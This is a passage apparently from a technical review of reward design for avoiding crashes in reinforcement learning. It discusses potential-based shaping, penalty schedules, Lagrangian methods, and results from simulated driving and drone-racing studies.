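The agent loses 9.9 of reward when it enters danger and gets it back later, whether it escapes or crashes. If it stays in danger, it regains it 0.1 at a time. After discounting, the extra rewards always add up to zero for an episode that starts in safety.

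A danger score used this way therefore cannot make the best policy safer. In the running example, driving for 10 steps and then crashing is still worth 9.6 and parking is still worth 0, so the car's best policy is to crash, however large λ is.

These rewards can still help the agent learn. In tabular Q-learning, adding them has the same effect as starting with different value estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* credits this result to Wiewiora. With λ = 10, the agent learns as if it had initially valued every action in a danger state at −10. It tends to try other routes first, but experience can correct the estimate if the danger score was wrong. A plain danger penalty, by contrast, keeps lowering the return however much the agent learns.

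A designer can therefore use both a crash penalty and a potential. In the running example, a penalty of 20 makes parking the best policy, and the potential gives the agent negative feedback several steps before a crash. The potential affects how quickly the agent learns, but not which policy is best.

If the crash state has a potential of −K instead of zero, the last step adds −γK to the reward, which is a crash penalty of γK. For the car to park when the crash comes after 10 steps, K must exceed 10.7, so the threshold for the penalty is still 10.6. A programmer who forgets the terminal condition and leaves F at 1 in the crash state accidentally adds a crash penalty of about λ. This may make the agent safer, but only if λ is large enough.

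Some designers deliberately give up the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task with a reward only for reaching the goal. With a terminal potential of zero, every finite episode that misses the goal has the same return from a given start, whether the agent nearly succeeded or failed immediately. The method keeps nonzero potentials in terminal states so that the agent learns faster, although this may change the best policy.

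A learned danger score changes during training, but Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds for potentials that change over time, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. For the terms to cancel, the program must subtract the same value for a state that it added one step earlier, even if the state's score has since changed.

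The other difficulty is that the Q-values shift by different amounts for different actions when the score depends on the action, as the negative-avoidance function D(s,a) does. Suppose braking has a value of 50 and a danger score of 0, while driving on has a value of 45 and a danger score of 1. With a potential of −10D(s,a), the learned values are 50 for braking and 55 for driving on, so an agent that picks the highest value chooses the dangerous action.

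*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) corrects this by adding the potential back when choosing an action, which returns the value of driving on to 45. However, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a published method for converting any extra reward into a potential can still change the best policy.

### When the agent gives up too early

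A penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged can still prevent an agent from learning it. Suppose a robot earns 1 for pressing a button and loses 0.2 for hitting something else. A beginner that succeeds once in 20 attempts loses 0.14 per attempt on average, so it does better to keep still. A robot that succeeds 19 times in 20 would earn 0.94 per attempt on average, but one that has learned to keep still gets no practice and may never become that skilled.

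Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, observed this with a simulated robot arm that had to press a button set in a box and was penalised for touching any other part of the box. They compared two methods that train several policies at once and encourage them to solve the task in different ways. One, Domino, improves its policies by trying small variations. The other, their own, first searches for complete movements that work, then trains the policies partly on those movements.

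With a much larger collision penalty, Domino's policies stopped touching the button and their returns fell almost to zero. The new method's returns also fell but stayed much higher, and all its policies still pressed the button. So even with the larger penalty, there was a better policy than keeping still, and Domino failed to find it.

A milder version of the problem appeared even with the normal penalty. When Braun and colleagues made the arm explore by adding noise to its network's parameters, it hit the box so often that the final policies tended to avoid the button.

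MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined how a penalty blocks learning. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk over obstacles, rewarding it for moving forward and penalising it for falling. The agent learned a separate estimate of the return for each part of the reward, rather than a single estimate for the whole. They then removed one estimate at a time and measured how much this changed the direction in which the algorithm would adjust the robot's action.

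Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for walking. A robot that moves at random falls often and hardly ever walks, so it learns about the penalty first. Its estimate of future forward progress was close to zero, and in many episodes it stood still. As the robot improved, the reward for walking became the stronger influence. Robots trained with a constant penalty still learned good policies eventually, so in this case the penalty delayed learning but didn't prevent it.

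An ablation in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how sensitive a penalised agent can be to the design of its signals. A Q-learning agent with a fixed penalty weight was penalised for breaking a safety rule in a grid world. The rule depended on the order of events, and a counter-like device with 22 states tracked progress towards breaking it. The ablation added potential-based terms to the penalty in two ways.

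The first version of the penalty penalised the agent for moving closer to a violation. The agent learned the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. The second based the penalty on the number of steps needed to return the tracking device to its initial state, and both safety and reward improved. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that small changes to a penalty can upset the balance between safety and reward.

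The theorem guarantees that potential-based terms leave the best policy unchanged, but not that an agent will find that policy in a limited training run, so the collapse does not necessarily contradict it. The theorem also requires bounded potentials, while the more successful version assigned an infinite value to violations. The ablation covers a single task and does not show whether the collapse came from a changed best policy or from blocked learning.

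### Raising the penalty during training

MacGlashan and colleagues gradually raised the weight of the walking robot's penalty for falling from 0.01 to 1, the kind of increase Knox and colleagues suggest for driving. In ten training runs per version, robots with the rising penalty made significantly more forward progress over the first 200,000 updates than those with a constant one. Both versions ended with the same penalty, so the schedule improved learning without changing the final objective.

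After an initial period of τ updates, the weight at update t follows

w = tanh(β(t − τ))

with β = 0.0004 and τ = 100. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the weight as coming close to 1 after a million updates, but with these constants it would already reach 0.96 after about 5,000. Anyone copying the schedule should therefore check its units and plot the curve first.

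A schedule also leaves the penalty too small for part of training. Suppose the crash penalty in the running example rises steadily from 0 to 20 over 1,000 episodes. Crashing remains the best policy until the penalty passes 10.6, after about 530 episodes. The car must then still be exploring enough to discover that parking has become better. The early crashes may be acceptable in a simulator, but they would be expensive on a real robot.

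Shaping rewards should instead shrink during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which gradually reduces the extra reward to zero so that the agent finishes training on the original task. The same approach could remove a danger penalty that helps an agent early in training but would force it to take detours once it is skilled. It would not suit a crash penalty, because removing that penalty could make crashing the best policy again.

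### Separate estimates of reward and risk

MacGlashan and colleagues could change the penalty's weight easily because their agent estimated each part of the return separately. The total is

Q(s,a) = Q_task(s,a) + w × Q_fail(s,a)

Q_fail is the expected return from a crash penalty of 1. In the running example, driving on has a Q_task of 9.6 and a Q_fail of −0.90. Both are 0 for parking, so the designer can see that the car will prefer parking once the weight w exceeds 10.6. With a single estimate, the designer would see only the total and have to retrain the estimate after every change of w.

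This calculation works because there are only two options. In a larger task, the estimates describe the current policy, and a new weight will lead the agent to a different one. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the old estimates do not predict how the new policy will perform.

Separate estimates can also reveal errors that a total would hide. In a simulated landing task, the estimate for the crash penalty drifted above zero after the agent had learned to land, even though a crash can never bring a positive reward. The error was worst with a small replay buffer, which fits the earlier evidence that agents forget crashes when crashes become rare in their data. Capping the target at zero kept the estimate negative but did not change how well the agent learned to land.

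Learning several estimates is harder than learning one. On a four-legged robot that rarely fell, even before training, the few early terminations caused large errors in the separate estimates, and the agent performed worse than one with a single estimate. A method that balances the competing updates solved this, but it slowed training from 174 to 26 updates per second in a speed test on the walking task.

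### Letting the penalty adjust itself

A designer may know how many failures are acceptable but not which penalty would achieve that number. Lagrangian methods learn the penalty weight, or multiplier, during training. The designer sets a limit d on the average cost per episode, such as 0.05 falls. The agent maximises its return minus w times the cost, and the program regularly updates w:

w ← max(0, w + η(c − d))

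Here c is the recent average cost and η is the step size. The penalty rises while the agent fails more often than the limit allows and falls while it fails less often.

In the running example, suppose d is 0.05, η is 0.1 and the car always adopts the best policy for the current penalty. At first the penalty is 0 and the car crashes in every episode. Each update adds 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the penalty passes the threshold of 10.6 after 112 updates. The car then parks, and each update lowers the penalty by 0.005. Once the penalty drops below the threshold, the car crashes again and the next update raises the penalty by 0.095.

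From then on, the car crashes about once in every 20 episodes, as the limit allows, but it does this by switching between a policy that always crashes and one that never does. If the designer stops training while the car is using the first policy, the finished car crashes every time. The multiplier finds the right size of penalty, but it is still hard to set an exact crash rate with a penalty.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, compared plain PPO with two constrained methods on simulated walking robots, and set a limit of 0.05 falls per episode for both constrained methods. PPO-Lagrangian penalises falls using a learned multiplier. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update to policies predicted to stay within the limit. The team's own method, also called SafeExplorer, hands control to a previously trained recovery controller when the robot leaves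 a safe region.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. Falls are totals for the whole of training.

| Method | HalfCheetah: falls | Ant: falls | Ant: return | Go1: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 259 | 17,458 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 1,530 | 12,859 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 1,153 | 37,364 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 2,698 | 830 |

On HalfCheetah, where staying upright is easy, the two constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, stayed within the limit, with returns of 2,768 and 2,743, compared with 3,855 for SafeExplorer. Both exceeded the limit on the two harder robots. On Go1, CPO ended with 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times the limit, and earned about a tenth of plain PPO's return.

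On Ant, the constrained methods had fewer falls and higher returns than plain PPO, so limiting falls does not always make a policy overly cautious. The constrained methods also rescaled their observations and rewards, which may explain part of the gain.

SafeExplorer's totals leave out the falls from training its recovery controller. With those included, Daneshmand and colleagues report that PPO had 21.3 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, 2.0 times as many on Ant and 2.8 times as many on Go1. This implies about 180, 18,800 and 6,200 falls for SafeExplorer, respectively. By that count, both constrained methods had fewer falls than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, but SafeExplorer still had the fewest on Go1.

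The same study also tested a fixed penalty by comparing two further methods that used the recovery controller and differed mainly in that one subtracted 1 from the reward when the controller intervened. Go1 fell 5,410 times with the penalty and 1,753 times without it. On the other two robots, the difference was within the variation between runs. The penalty may have encouraged falling as a way to escape further penalties, but the study did not test this explanation.

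A learned multiplier can also produce an agent that is too cautious. In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's tasks, the agent had to reach a goal on a slippery grid without touching lava, and at least 95% of episodes had to be safe. Over ten training runs, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a third constrained method earned no reward, and between 93.9% and 98.2% of their episodes were safe. Q-learning with a fixed penalty weight of 10 earned 0.998 out of 1, and 99.8% of its episodes were safe.

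Early accidents may have raised the multiplier before the agents had found the goal, leaving them little reason to move. But the fixed penalty was not reliably better. On a second version of the grid, Q-learning with a fixed penalty earned 0.414, while the three constrained methods earned 0.495 to 0.689.

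## What has worked in simulated driving and in flight

The early lane-keeping test in TORCS reported no crash rates, but recent studies of complete driving and flight systems do count failures. Besides their failure penalties, these systems differ in their simulators, learning algorithms and amounts of training data, any of which can change how often the agent crashes. They usually handle failure by ending the episode, subtracting a penalty, scaling down the reward the agent earns, or penalising the agent for coming close to obstacles, and most combine several of these methods.

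MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, uses a typical reward scheme. By default, the car earns about 1 point for each metre along the road, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for reaching its destination. Hitting a vehicle or an object, or leaving the road, ends the episode and deducts 5 points. The deduction cancels only about five metres of progress, so almost all of the loss is the reward the car would have earned on the rest of the route.

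### Losing the rest of the journey

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, relied mainly on this loss to train a car in the CARLA simulator. The car has to follow a route through town traffic and receives exact information about its surroundings. Its reward at each step is

reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for minor faults. Colliding or running a red light ends the episode with T = 1. Other serious faults, such as leaving the road or running a stop sign, end it with T = 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that a policy early in training, when it crashes often, would not learn to stay parked.

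A training route is 1 kilometre long and worth 100 points, so the explicit penalty of 1 point equals 10 metres of progress. A crash also forfeits future progress, which is worth about 4.6 points at CaRL's average test speed of 16.4 kilometres per hour, with ten steps per second and γ = 0.99. A car that crashes therefore loses about 5.6 points, less than a fifth of which comes from the explicit penalty. This is still far too little to make the car prefer parking to a risky journey. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points and a parked car earns none, so CaRL's reward fails the test that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier driving rewards.

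Early termination does not penalise a car that has no reward left to earn. Jaeger and colleagues found this in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. Each scene lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route sooner. Agents rewarded only for route progress drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions.

To fix this, the team added a survival bonus of 0.4 points per step, up to 60 points per scene. Completing the route earns the remaining 40 points. The bonus gives the car an incentive to avoid crashing even after it has finished its route. The team reports no collision figures for training without the bonus, so the size of its effect is unknown.

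Drone racing offers a more direct comparison between termination and a crash penalty. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly through a series of gates using its camera and motion sensors. The drone earns 5 points per metre of progress towards the next gate and up to 30 points for passing through it, and loses points for spinning too fast. Hitting a gate or the ground ends the episode with a final reward of zero.

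Verraest and colleagues also tried penalties for hitting a gate, but found that they hindered learning and added no benefit beyond that of losing future reward. This is the only direct report on a crash penalty from any of these driving and flight systems, and it gives neither the size of the penalties nor any supporting results.

The reward scale makes their finding plausible. The drone makes 90 decisions per second with γ = 0.997. If it flies towards the gates at 10 metres per second, its future progress is worth about 185 points, excluding gate bonuses. A crash forfeits that reward, so a crash penalty of 10 would increase the loss by only about 5%. An untrained drone has much less future reward to lose, so the same penalty would be a far larger share of its loss and might discourage it from approaching the gates.

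SkyDreamer also learns to predict crashes. Its world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, estimates whether the episode will continue. The policy trains on sequences of 16 steps, or 0.18 seconds, generated by this model, so it can learn from a crash that occurs only in the predictions, as it can in Thomas and colleagues' method.

The trained policy worked on real drones without further tuning. On three small tracks, it completed all 75 laps without a crash, reaching 13 metres per second. This count excludes one flight that the team aborted because the software failed to register that the drone had passed a gate. On a larger track, where the drone reached 21 metres per second, five of six flights succeeded. The drone that crashed had a camera mounted at an angle outside the range used in training. In three of the successful flights, the drone touched a gate and kept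 flying.

### Rewarding a safety margin

As with Hao's robot arm, punishing only collisions gives the agent no direct reason to keep its distance. SkyDreamer addresses this without penalising nearness, by using a gate bonus that is highest at the centre and falls to zero at the edge.

Verraest and colleagues also made training stricter than testing. They set the effective gate size to 0.8 metres in training and 1.0 metre in simulated evaluation, so a pass that would narrowly succeed in evaluation ends the episode in training. Virtual gates in front of and behind each real one make the drone approach and leave cleanly.

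The episode ends before impact if the drone descends faster than 1 metre per second or tilts by more than 60 degrees while within half a metre of the ground. Massiani and colleagues' analysis supports this kind of rule, because a smaller penalty is enough when the episode ends at an early sign of failure. The drone learned to climb from its starting podium before accelerating towards the first gate.

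CaRL creates a margin by scaling down the reward for progress. Driving on the pavement or in the oncoming lane earns nothing. Speeding reduces the reward gradually, to zero at 8 kilometres per hour over the limit. At each step, the program projects all road users one second ahead at constant speed. If the car's projected path meets another road user, progress earns half as much reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

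At CaRL's average speed, the car loses about 2.3 points for such a near miss, roughly two fifths of what it loses for a crash. As a side effect, the rule reduces the loss from a crash immediately after a near miss from 5.6 points to about 3.3, because the near miss has already halved the value of the car's future progress.

Unlike subtracting penalties, scaling the reward by factors that never fall below zero means that minor faults cannot make it negative, so the car never gains by crashing to escape further penalties. Chane-Sane and colleagues' softer terminations have the same property when all rewards are non-negative.

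Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with the one used by Roach, the earlier CARLA agent that received advice about its last ten seconds. Roach's reward adds separate terms for matching a desired speed, position and direction. A car stopped at a red light matches the desired speed, so it keeps collecting reward. Some agents therefore learned to wait at green lights until the lights turned red again, which also avoided the risk of a collision.

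The next table gives the driving score for each reward. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction. The batch size is the number of steps the algorithm uses for each update. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Reward | Batch of 256 steps | Batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach: sum of several terms | 34 | 2 |
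| CaRL: scaled route progress | 21 | 38 |

The simulator and the learning algorithm were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the best reward depends on the batch size. With the larger batch, agents using Roach's reward on many routes got stuck at a local optimum of not driving. The comparison provides little evidence about how to treat crashes, because the two rewards differ mainly in how they score ordinary driving.

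Roach's score rose from 22 to 33 when the team replaced Roach's training settings with a standard set that omits the advice. Several other settings changed too, so the advice was not necessarily harmful, but Roach evidently did not need it to reach the higher score.

For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version that added the terms for speed, comfort and near misses instead of multiplying by them. The overall score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1, but the collision score barely changed, from 97.05 to 97.09 out of 100. The additive version also had twice as much training data, so even the overall gain may not be due to the change in reward.

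In preliminary CARLA experiments, adding reward terms for speed, comfort and near misses made driving worse, because a parked car got full marks on all of them. The nuPlan simulator itself discourages parking, because the scene starts with the car already moving at a human driver's speed, and replayed traffic may run into it if it stops. A reward that works in nuPlan may therefore fail elsewhere.

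### One policy for many collision penalties

A single penalty also fixes a single attitude to risk. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training one network to drive under many penalties. The network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in their simulator, Gigaflow, so it learns by interacting with copies of itself, which is a form of self-play.

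Each road user gets rewards for reaching its goals, avoiding collisions and staying in its lane. It loses reward for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating too sharply. The program randomly chooses the weight of each reward term for each road user and gives these weights to the network as input. A driver with a high collision weight therefore shares the road with others who take more risks, and it cannot see their weights.

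Gigaflow's network was trained with a range of penalties, so engineers can switch between them by changing the network's inputs, for example to make the policy more cautious, without retraining it. MacGlashan and colleagues' separate estimates, by contrast, describe only the current policy.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, on eight maps with 136 kilometres of road. As the drivers improved, most of this experience became uneventful, so the program discarded up to 80% of the steps and kept those where an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. Self-play also makes situations harder as training goes on, because the surrounding traffic improves along with the agent (*TerraZero*, 2026).

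Without any danger labels, the network that estimates future reward learned to give low values to positions where the car was cornering too fast or closing quickly on another vehicle. Ordinary reinforcement learning can evidently produce something like a danger map with enough experience, although the team did not test whether a separate danger model would have helped.

Gigaflow's policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The team attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians walking into the car and two to other drivers running red lights. In Waymax, another simulator based on recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team considered five of them avoidable and the policy's fault. The policy had never trained on either simulator.

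In a longer test on Gigaflow's own roads, cars travelled more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable. For this test, the team set every road user to put safety first, which real drivers cannot count on. They also reduced the random disturbances and let the cars react more often.

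*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with different software, as a step towards driving on real roads in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies performed worse than Gigaflow's. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested only in simulation and did not compare random collision weights with a fixed weight.

### Distance and speed as warnings

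*Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a danger signal in driving. Its approach was modelled on the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The agent learned defensive driving with fewer safety violations and performed about as well as 30 licensed human drivers in a set of dangerous situations.

Distance to the nearest obstacle is a simpler warning that needs no danger model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AirDreamer*, used it to train a drone that has to reach a goal in an unfamiliar, cluttered space with only a forward-facing depth camera. The main terms of the reward are:

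- 100 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode
- −5 for coming within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, which counts as a collision and also ends the episode
- 10 per metre of progress towards the goal
- −5 × (1 − d)² per step when the nearest obstacle is at a distance d of less than 1 metre

Another term keeps the drone at the right height. The drone receives the nearness penalty at each of its 20 decisions per second, though Liu and colleagues call the penalty small. At half a metre from a wall, it is 1.25 per step, so four steps at that distance add up to the same penalty as a collision. A drone flying straight towards its goal at 1.1 metres per second, the average speed in most of the real flights, receives only 0.55 per step for progress.

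The drone still has a good reason to fly through narrow gaps. It loses at least 23 points in the roughly 18 steps it takes to pass through a gap 1 metre wide and 1 metre long, but it gains 100 for reaching the goal. However, an agent that has not yet learned to reach the goal would lose less by hitting the wall than by staying beside it. A penalty per time step can cause the same problem.

In simulation, AirDreamer reached the goal in 59.3% of 150 runs on five difficult maps. DepthNav, the best of three comparison methods, reached it in 54.0%. The difference of 5.3 percentage points, or about eight runs, is much smaller than the reported variation of 14 to 16 points. The study does not separate collisions from other failures, so it is unclear which method crashed less.

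A real drone completed all six test layouts, including a C-shaped trap, a kind of obstacle that was not in its training. It first had to fly 3 metres away from the goal to escape the trap. The team tested the effects of network size, random variation in the simulated drone and control over camera direction, but never removed the collision penalty or the nearness penalty.

Distance to obstacles can also be a poor measure of risk. *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy that only sets a drone's speed limit. A conventional planner chooses the path, and the speed limit hardly changes where it runs, so a penalty for flying near obstacles would lower the policy's reward for something it does not control. A path close to a tree is also not necessarily more dangerous if the drone can follow it accurately.

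Zhao and colleagues accept that a distance penalty may work when the policy controls the drone's movements directly. AirDreamer's policy sets the drone's direction and speed, so their objection does not apply to it.

Their own penalty is proportional to the square of the drone's speed, so the penalty for failing at 3 metres per second is four times the penalty at 1.5. The episode ends and the penalty applies if the drone collides, has to make an emergency stop or cannot find a new path in time.

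The squared-speed penalty has an advantage that the team does not mention. It gives an agent in an irrecoverable state a reason to brake, while a fixed crash penalty gives it little. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 20 metres from a pedestrian and cannot stop in time. Full braking would still reduce the impact speed to about 9 metres per second, which would cut the squared-speed penalty by 80%. A fixed penalty would be almost the same whether or not the car braked.

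Because failures were rare and partly random, the policy learned poorly from this penalty alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained it in two stages. In the first, they estimated danger from the distance, size and number of nearby obstacles, then rewarded slow flight where the danger was high and fast flight where it was low. In the second, they replaced this guidance with a reward for speed. They applied the terminal penalty in both stages.

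In 50 simulated flights, the policy trained in both stages succeeded about as often as a drone with a constant speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, but flew considerably faster. Policies trained in only one of the stages did worse. This is the clearest isolated result among the drone studies. Like shaping rewards that fade during training, a crude measure of danger helped the policy start learning but was a poor final objective. The test did not vary the terminal penalty, so it cannot show whether a penalty based on squared speed works better than a fixed one.

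In real flights through artificial clutter, a drone with a constant speed limit of 2.5 metres per second failed in half its trials, counting emergency stops and planning delays as well as collisions. With the learned policy, it succeeded in almost all of its trials. In outdoor flights among trees and bamboo, the drone flew slowly through a narrow gap between two trunks and slowed further when it detected a bamboo stem behind a tree.

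### Changes that reduce crashes without a new penalty

CaRL's development shows how much the crash rate can change while the reward stays the same. The next table compares three versions of the agent. CARLA's benchmark counts collisions per kilometre.

| Version | Vehicle collisions | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees 30 metres ahead, 10 million steps | 1.41 | 94% | 41 |
| Sees 78 metres ahead, 10 million steps | 0.91 | 63% | 31 |
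| Sees 78 metres ahead, 300 million steps | 0.36 | 82% | 64 |

Collisions fell by about a third with the wider view. A car that sees only 30 metres ahead may detect fast traffic too late to avoid it, and no penalty can correct that. The second version could also choose its own lane, whereas the first followed a fixed line, so the wider view may not account for the whole improvement. Choosing its own lane also led the car to take more wrong turns and complete less of its route.

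Thirty times as much training, with larger batches, then reduced collisions by a further 60%. DRARL's car also crashed less when practice began at a more useful moment.

Comparisons between separate systems are much harder to interpret. On the same CARLA routes, Roach had 2.42 vehicle collisions per kilometre, and Jaeger and colleagues' reconstruction of another agent, Think2Drive, had 2.55. Think2Drive lost 1 point plus its speed in metres per second for each collision, so at 10 metres per second its penalty was 11 times CaRL's, yet it crashed about seven times as often as CaRL. This does not show that larger penalties cause crashes, because Think2Drive also used a different learning algorithm and a different reward for progress, and trained on about 2 million steps instead of 300 million.

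A conventional rule-based driver, PDM-Lite, had 0.18 vehicle collisions per kilometre, half CaRL's rate. PDM-Lite drove more slowly and had advance information about the dangerous situations on the route, which no real car would have.

CaRL and Gigaflow treat collisions very differently, but in nuPlan's reactive traffic, the version of CaRL tuned for nuPlan scored 93.1 and Gigaflow scored 93.8. CaRL trained for about 1 billion steps and Gigaflow for about 1 trillion, but the total computing requirements were similar because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster. Only CaRL was trained on nuPlan's own data. Because of these differences, the nearly equal scores cannot show which treatment of collisions is better.
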